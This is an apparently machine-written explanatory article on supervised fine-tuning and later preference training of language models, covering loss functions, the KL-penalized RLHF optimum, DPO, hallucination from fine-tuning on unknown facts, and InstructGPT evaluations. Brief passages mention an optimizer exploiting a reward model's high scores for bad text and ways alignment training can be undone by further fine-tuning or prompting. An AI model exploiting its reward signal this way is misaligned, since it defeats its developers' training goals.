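# Supervised fine-tuning of language models and its relation to later alignment training

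## From text predictor to assistant: the stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one stage in training an AI assistant. A developer starts with a large language model, a neural network that can continue any piece of text, and trains it further on example prompts paired with example answers until it produces answers of that kind. More training usually follows, based on people's preferences between answers or on rewards for correct ones. Developers use the term "post-training" for all training after the initial, very large round of text prediction.

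A chatbot user sees only the combined result of these stages and can't tell which of them taught it to answer questions and which taught it to decline some. Researchers sometimes can, because a few developers publish the model as it stood after each stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, together with the training data. Researchers can use such releases to study what SFT contributes, how a model stopped after SFT differs from one that completed every stage, and how easily someone could reverse the result of the training.

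### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining produces a base model by fitting a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the pretraining loss as the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the training data.

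Under this loss, a question is text to continue, like any other. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives the usual example. After "What is the capital of France?" a base model might ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of questions is plausible text. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line on a web page.

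A constructed example, with no real model behind it, shows one prompt at three points in training:

| Model | Constructed continuation of "Why is the sky darker on a high mountain?" |
|---|---|
| Base model | "Why do stars twinkle? Why does the Moon look bigger near the horizon? Turn to page 14 for the answers." |
| SFT-only model | "Because there is less air above you to scatter sunlight." |
| Model after preference training | "There is less air above you. A blue sky is sunlight that air has scattered toward your eyes, so with less air overhead, less of that light reaches you and the sky looks darker. Astronauts see the extreme case: a black sky in full daylight." |

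SFT has changed the kind of text the model produces, and the preference stage has changed how full the answer is, assuming the people who compared answers liked explanations. In real models, the effects of the stages are less distinct.

Base models have also changed since GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues follow the main pretraining run with a "midtraining" run of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately includes instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the instruction-following of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often various base models try to answer a question. The Qwen2.5 models did so 100% of the time when given only the question, while the Llama and DeepSeek base models tried more often when the question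 was placed in a suitable template. The term "base model" therefore refers to a stage of training, not a fixed behavior, and when researchers credit SFT with teaching a model to answer questions, the result may be due to their choice of base model.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The example answers in SFT are called demonstrations. People write them, or another model (the teacher model) generates them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss in its standard form, which splits into a sum over the tokens of the answer:

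$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its demonstration, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of examples in it, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$ after $x$. Suppose $y$ has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the loss is $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

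Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to different data and fewer tokens. The network still receives the prompt as context, but developers usually leave its tokens out of the loss, a practice known as prompt masking. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that the model should learn to produce responses, not to predict what users type. In conversations with several turns, some developers count only the assistant's last reply in the loss, while others count all of its replies and mask only the user's messages.

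To tell the two sides apart, the model needs a chat template, a set of fixed markers around each message. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a third closes a turn. An assistant in use is still a text predictor. The software gives it a text that ends with the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the closing marker. The same chapter describes a small training run in which the 1-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) learns to do this. At first it rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers. After a few hundred training steps on a set of demonstrations, it gives short answers to the same prompts and then stops.

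The weight updates are small. OLMo 2's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT, thirty times lower. (Olmo 3's SFT rate was higher, at 5 to $8\times10^{-5}$, partly because each of its batches held more text.)

SFT teaches a model to imitate demonstrations, so it has the weaknesses of imitation. During training the model always continues the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike any demonstration, where further mistakes are more likely. Jiang and colleagues trace this problem to older work on robots and other agents that copy experts. Liu and colleagues add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to write down. People find it much easier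 to say which of two answers is better.

### Training on preferences and rewards

Preference optimization uses judgments of that kind. In the classic version the developer first fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Liu and colleagues use a real comparison as their running example: asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human judge preferred the second answer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

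$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response whose reward is one point higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against this reward model. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically PPO, proximal policy optimization, which limits the size of each step) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training on answers that the model has just generated itself is called on-policy training, and SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations lacks it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state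 the usual objective, in slightly different notation, as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT-only model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely give. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how far it can change to increase reward.

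The penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate fitted to a certain range of answers. Far outside that range, it may give high scores to bad text, and without the penalty an optimizer will find such text. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is also meant to preserve variety, so that the model does not collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, optimizes the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. It trains directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model. This is possible because the RLHF objective has a known exact solution.

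Some tasks need no human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on another set of open models from the Allen Institute, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program. The program compares the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or tests whether a text obeys a stated constraint. Correct answers received 10 points and all others received none. The final 8-billion-parameter model used $\beta=0.05$. With that value, if the model makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 10% more probable than the reference model would, the logarithm of the ratio is about 95 and the penalty is about 4.8 points, roughly half the reward for a correct answer.

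Not every developer keeps the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models has none. Without the penalty, the earlier stages influence the outcome only through the starting weights.

### The SFT-only model in the later stages

In the classic pipeline, the SFT-only model has three uses after its own training ends. First, reinforcement learning starts from its weights and adjusts them. Second, it generates answers that people compare. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, most of the comparison data came from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO. Third, it is the reference model in the KL penalty. The reward model also commonly starts as a copy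 of the SFT-only model, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

A weakness in SFT can therefore persist through later training. If the SFT-only model almost never produces a certain kind of answer, people seldom get to compare such answers, the reward model learns little about them, and the penalty discourages moving toward them. *Tulu 3* provides some evidence on the effect of the starting point. It compares the same mathematics training run from a DPO model and from the weaker SFT-only model that the DPO model was built on. Both reached the same reward on the training questions, but the SFT-only model had to move further from its starting point, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test questions. DPO also largely depends on an SFT-like step. When no SFT-only model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by training on the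 preferred answers alone.

Newer recipes vary the order of these stages. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 with a first round of SFT, a long run of reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT, and then more reinforcement learning. The second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples, many of them generated by the model from the first reinforcement learning run and then filtered. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning and then distill them into one. Others skip SFT and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which *SimpleRL-Zoo* calls zero RL.

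The source of the demonstrations complicates comparisons between training stages. InstructGPT's demonstrations came from people, while Tülu 3's roughly one million came largely from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been through preference training. A model trained only with SFT on such data imitates preference-trained models, even though its own training used no reward model. Its good behavior is therefore weak evidence about what human demonstrations alone would achieve.

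### What "aligned" and "undone" mean

"Aligned" can mean anything from "does as it is told" to "shares human values". The experiments on these training stages measure behavior, so "aligned" below refers only to whether a model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests, and answers honestly, and to what values it expresses when asked.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they had to use stand-ins for honesty and harmlessness. Measuring honesty would require comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, which they could not read, so they measured whether the statements were true. For harmlessness, they first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful. This required too much guessing about how people would use the output, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether it would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.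 The preferences used in training were those of about 40 contract labelers and the researchers who instructed them. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. The labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

No stage guarantees alignment, even in this sense. SFT lowers the average loss on a set of demonstrations, and RLHF raises the average score from an estimated reward, both using prompts that the developer collected. Neither sets a limit on what the model does with a prompt unlike those. OpenAI described its own InstructGPT models as "far from fully aligned or fully safe" in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

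The same announcement gives a reason to think such training is reversible. OpenAI said it "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. On that view, most of the base model remains. The figure dates from 2022, though, and Lambert reports that post-training compute has grown rapidly since.

Undoing can mean changing the weights, either by training the model further on other data or by editing them directly. That requires access to the weights or to a service that fine-tunes them, and the change lasts. It can also mean changing only the text the model sees, which includes the user's request, whatever comes before it, and the chat template. This leaves the weights as they were, and the effect ends when the text is removed. Changing the text can still have a clear effect. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a prompted GPT-3 to compare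 with InstructGPT, so two of them each spent an hour looking for passages to put before users' instructions. The team kept the passage that led GPT-3 to give the answers the reward model scored highest. Labelers liked GPT-3's answers clearly more with that passage, although its weights had not changed.

The results of undoing training also vary. A model that stops refusing certain requests but still answers in full, polite paragraphs has lost one trained behavior and remains an assistant. If it responds to a question about France with a question about Germany, it has moved back toward its base model's behavior, which is called reversion.

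## What theory says each stage can do

The RLHF objective rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from the SFT-only model. Its exact solution shows how much of the final behavior SFT has already determined, at least when training reaches the optimum. Other theoretical work covers what a model can't learn by imitation and whether it can learn those things from a reward.

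### The ideal result of RLHF

Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, give the solution in closed form. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is a sum over all possible answers, and it can take this form:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

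$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It depends only on the rewards and the reference model, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, whose probability for each answer is the SFT-only model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/$\beta$) and then rescaled.

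Suppose the SFT-only model gives one of three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | SFT-only probability | Reward | Ideal probability, $\beta=1$ | Ideal probability, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At $\beta=1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. C has the highest reward, but B remains the most likely answer because the SFT-only model gave it three times as often as C. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, which makes C the most likely answer.

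Suppose there is also an answer D with the highest reward, 3, to which the SFT-only model gives a probability of one in a million. Its ideal probability is about nine in a million at $\beta=1$ and about one in 20,000 at $\beta=0.5$. The SFT-only model makes C 100,000 times as likely as D, so D would need a reward about $\beta\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5\beta$ higher than C's to become as likely. With a substantial penalty, then, the ideal preference stage reweights answers that the SFT-only model already gives and rarely makes an answer likely if that model almost never gives it.

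In practice, many developers use a weak penalty. At $\beta=0.05$, the value used for the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, D needs to beat C by only 0.58 points, and it would get nearly all the probability in the ideal result. The difficulty is then finding D, because in on-policy training the model learns only from answers it generates. A batch of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million answer. Long runs draw more samples, and they can also make D more likely if it shares its opening steps with answers that already earn some reward.

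Some developers update the reference model during training. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) penalized departures from the model that generated the current data. Each new round then multiplies the response probabilities by exp(reward/$\beta$) again, so two ideal rounds at $\beta=1$ produce the $\beta=0.5$ column of the table, and ten would be equivalent to $\beta=0.1$.

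Training can stall when the model rarely produces the desired answer, even without a strong penalty. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses a reward based on the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. If the model starts with almost no chance of reaching that answer, it learns nothing from this reward.

Penalizing a model for moving away from the SFT-only model also does not guarantee safe behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers a model that imitates a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator is unsure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. The penalty for such an action is therefore modest, and RL will favor the action if its reward is high enough. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but computing it is not yet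 practical. The penalty's actual effect on a model's values has to be measured.

### How DPO follows

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ turns it around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example at $\beta=1$, training multiplied C's probability by 3.43 and A's by 0.46. The logarithms of those factors are 1.23 and −0.77, which differ by 2, the same as the difference between the two rewards. Anyone who has the trained model and its reference model can therefore calculate the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt.

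That constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$, would be very expensive to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. It doesn't matter for comparisons, though. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining terms into the usual loss for a reward model and obtain the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

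Here $\rho_\theta$ is positive for an answer that training has made more likely. Updates are stronger for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. In practice, a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO's derivation assumes that the network can represent the ideal model, but a real network has a limited number of parameters and may be unable to. Gopalan (2025) argues in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that DPO can therefore produce a model that is worse than the one it started from, or that contradicts the preferences in its data. These failures are hard to predict because they depend on which comparisons the data contain. Gopalan proposes a small addition to the algorithm that avoids them.

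### What imitation leaves out

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning has to give every demonstration some probability, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If one in ten demonstrations for a kind of question contains the same mistake, the model with the lowest average loss makes the mistake one time in ten. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people hold. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not state it as true half the time.

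By contrast, the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so a model can stop giving an answer altogether and incur only a limited penalty. In the example above, the penalty for dropping A and keeping B and C in their old proportions is only $0.92\beta$, although A was the SFT-only model's most common answer.

The SFT loss also doesn't distinguish between better and worse wrong answers, whereas a reward can. Suppose a demonstration gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the model assigns it a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.36 whether the other 0.3 goes to Sydney, to an insult or to a question about New Zealand. In practice, the base model's existing tendencies determine where most of that probability goes, so SFT relies on pretraining to keep the alternatives reasonable.

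The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg treats this as a difference between kinds of feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), he points out that if a careless demonstrator leaves out the examples that would expose a wrong idea, a learner can discover the mistake only by trying an answer and being told it is wrong. Some experimental evidence supports the value of negative feedback. Jiang and colleagues describe work in which training that only penalized incorrect answers substantially improved reasoning, and often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

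Imitation also has a weakness in long answers, because the early mistakes described above can build up. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance at each token of straying from the kind of text in its demonstrations. If it always recovered immediately, a 1,000-token answer would contain one bad token on average. If it never recovered, the average would be about 368, because every token after the first mistake would also be bad. Without recovery, the expected number of bad tokens in short answers grows with roughly the square of the length.

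The usual remedy for such compounding errors is to let the learner make mistakes and practice recovering from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains why reinforcement learning helps language models, because a model can't delete a token it has already produced. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, since they can write that a step was wrong and try another. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for practice in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. They argue that when the expert's feedback is noisy, plain imitation falls short and on-policy distillation, in which the model generates the text and a stronger model provides the feedback, works better.

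### SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning

Imitation and reward are closer mathematically than these contrasts suggest. The standard reinforcement learning update, the policy gradient, averages over answers the model generates and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the SFT update has the same form:

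$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $y^*$ is the demonstration, and $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is a reward of 1 for reproducing it exactly and 0 for anything else. The unusual division by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ exactly offsets how rarely the model produces the demonstration. If the model would produce it once in 100 attempts, that one success counts 100 times. SFT thus obtains the update without the model having to produce the demonstration itself.

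Wu and colleagues blame this inverse-probability weight for SFT's tendency to overfit, since it gives disproportionate influence to the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Their fix, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss for each token by the probability that the model currently gives it. If the correct token has probability $p$, SFT pushes up its logit (the network's raw score for that token) with strength $1-p$, while DFT does so with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ these strengths are 0.5 and 0.25. At $p=0.001$ they are 0.999 and about 0.001, so DFT has very little effect on the score of a very unlikely token.

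They trained models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions with SFT and with DFT, then averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On one olympiad benchmark, SFT lowered this model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. The three models already specialized in mathematics gained between 15 and 16 points from DFT. The general-purpose LLaMA-3.2-3B gained 3.5 points from DFT and 2.1 from SFT.

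One would expect that pattern if DFT mainly strengthens things a model can already partly do. It also suggests a drawback, because the weight that encourages overfitting also lets SFT teach a model something it would almost never produce by itself, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Removing the weight gives up part of that ability and makes SFT more like reinforcement learning, including in its dependence on what the model already does.

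### When judging is easier than answering

A reward model trained only on recorded comparisons can lose information about people's preferences, but it can't add any. The same is true of answers that the language model generates itself. It's therefore not obvious why using a reward model should beat training on the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same language model if training is perfect and the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards. They also prove a related result for SFT. In one simple version of a method that adds the model's own samples as examples of what not to write, the added samples don't change the average update.

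Yet on-policy methods usually perform better in practice. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training Pythia models, a family of open research models, to summarize text. Both used DPO with the same SFT-only starting model, settings and number of updates. The first used the recorded pairs. In the second, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the same recorded pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the on-policy version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of data.

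The evidence in this setting counted against several familiar explanations for the gap between the two versions. Both used the same optimizer and the same kind of penalty, so these could not explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the on-policy version barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make the search easier. On-policy training also improved a DPO model when all the recorded summaries came from the SFT-only model, so the improvement did not depend on a wide range of data.

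Swamy and colleagues propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training tends to find simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model learns the judging rule well from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among models that do well by such a simple rule, while direct training has to search among all models. One result supporting this is that a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of the summarizer's size.

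The explanation predicts that the on-policy advantage should vanish when judging a summary is no easier than writing one. Two experiments tested this. The first asked for two-word summaries, which require little planning, and the on-policy gain shrank to about one point. The second scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, and the gain disappeared. Judging summaries this way requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference could simply copy it.

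These are good tests because the result could easily have gone the other way. But they cover one task and a few small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they failed to refute the hypothesis. All their models had also been through SFT first, so the experiments compare ways of training on preferences. The explanation extends to demonstrations by analogy. A person may recognize a good proof or essay without being able to write one, and a model that learns what such people look for has an easier task than one that learns to write from examples. The explanation also implies that enough data would close the gap, because the examples would then determine the right answer in every case.

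### Demonstrations that teach guessing

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led work on ChatGPT, gave a different reason for reinforcement learning, which Goldberg wrote out the same month. When a demonstration answers a factual question and the model has already learned the fact, SFT teaches it to use that fact. If the model hasn't learned the fact, SFT still trains it to produce the answer. The model may memorize that one fact, which does little harm, but if it generalizes, it learns to give confident, specific answers whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Demonstrators can't avoid this by choosing questions carefully, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Demonstrations from another model have the same problem, since the teacher model's knowledge differs from the student's, and the student may even learn to say "I don't know"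 about facts it has learned.

Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A person who acts confidently usually has information that supports the action. A model that copies the action without having that information is in effect guessing it and then acting as if it knew, and its output doesn't show that it guessed. A model can also be more capable than its demonstrators. If it is better at arithmetic than they are, it will still use a calculator as often as they did.

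Rewards can discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Goldberg notes that the reward can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some SFT on such answers may have to come first, and that a badly chosen reward could make the model say it too often. Gao adds that the KL penalty applies to a correction in confidence just as it does to any other change.

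One reader of Goldberg's post asked why fine-tuning all the weights wouldn't add the missing facts, as pretraining does. Another objected that, in the InstructGPT paper, SFT-only models made things up less often than models with RLHF. A third replied that this held only for the largest model. The InstructGPT measurement is also less relevant than it looks, because it covered tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, while Schulman's argument concerns facts the model has to recall.

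Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim about demonstrations directly. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They called a fact "highly known" if the top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if all 170 attempts failed. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of examples and tested it on other questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent, first at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and then after 50 passes:

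| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, best stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, best stop | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model failed nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before. In mixed sets, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy suffered only as it learned them. Each additional 10% of the dataset made up of unknown facts the model had learned was associated with a loss of about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. At the best stopping point, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference.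 A developer who stops early may therefore see little of this effect.

Surprisingly, facts that the model recalled unreliably (the "maybe known" row) made better training data than facts it always got right, mainly because training on them improved its accuracy on other facts of that kind. Supervised fine-tuning evidently changed how well the model could recall what it knew, as well as the form of its answers.

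Schulman's argument requires that the model had learned to guess, which is less clear. Gekhman and colleagues note that the damage spread to types of question absent from the training data, which fits a general habit of unfounded answers. They also cite Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions in the way its training data responded to unfamiliar examples. But new facts could also simply interfere with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), for example, reports that after a model learns new facts, the names in them become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms because both would lower it on old facts.

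In their last experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall with longer training. Across all test questions, wrong answers dropped from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones from 43% to about 36%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of answering wrongly, though it also gives fewer correct answers, if the developer first finds out what the model knows. Finding this out took 170 attempts per question, for one model and answers of a few words. The researchers didn't train any model with rewards, so their results support Schulman's diagnosis of SFT but don't test his remedy.

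## What developers' training reports show

Developers' papers use realistic tasks to compare full-size models trained only with SFT to models trained further. They also contain many unquantified claims about what worked. One of the earliest papers covers a single task, summarizing Reddit posts.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to reproduce summaries that people had added to their own posts. These demonstrations came from 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. The researchers then applied RLHF to the supervised models, using hired labelers' comparisons of summaries.

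Labelers chose between a model's summary and the poster's own. They preferred the supervised model's summary 43% of the time, and the summary from a preference-trained model one-tenth its size 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters about 70% of the time, but those summaries were also longer. Adjusting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of this model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

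Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect overall score to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% of those from the preference-trained model. The supervised model had learned from the posters' summaries, but the posters wrote for other Reddit users and had never seen the labelers' criteria. Part of the preference-trained model's gain may therefore come from switching to the labelers' standard rather than from the training method.

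### InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, the same team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that checked how well they recognized sensitive content, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how they answered delicate prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues list 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set. Labelers wrote 11,295 of them, and the other 1,430 came from customers who had submitted them to earlier models. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the researchers paired a single labeler's instruction with different worked examples to make several prompts. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labelers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. Including the validation set, the demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of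 five novels.

The researchers trained on this small set for 16 passes. The model began to overfit after the first pass, meaning that its loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving. They continued because further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

The loss and the ratings can diverge because the loss depends on exact wording. Suppose an answer has two equally good opening words and demonstrators use each half the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.20, even though readers would like the answers just as much.

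The team also used the reward model to choose which SFT model to keep, so human comparisons influenced even the supervised model.

The main evaluation used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. These are the labelers' preferences among versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3:

| Model | Compared with | How often labelers preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (SFT, then RLHF) | GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
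| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a helpful passage before the prompt | 71% (±4) |
| InstructGPT | SFT-only model | 73% (±2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | SFT-only model | 30% (±2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | SFT-only model | 27% (±2) |

Ouyang and colleagues rank the models by win rate against the SFT-only model, with plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, the SFT-only model and InstructGPT. In direct comparisons, however, InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 about as often as it beat the SFT-only model, so under the Bradley–Terry assumption prompted GPT-3 and the SFT-only model would be about equal. The margins of error are a few points wide, but SFT's lead over a good prompt looks less secure than RLHF's lead over both.

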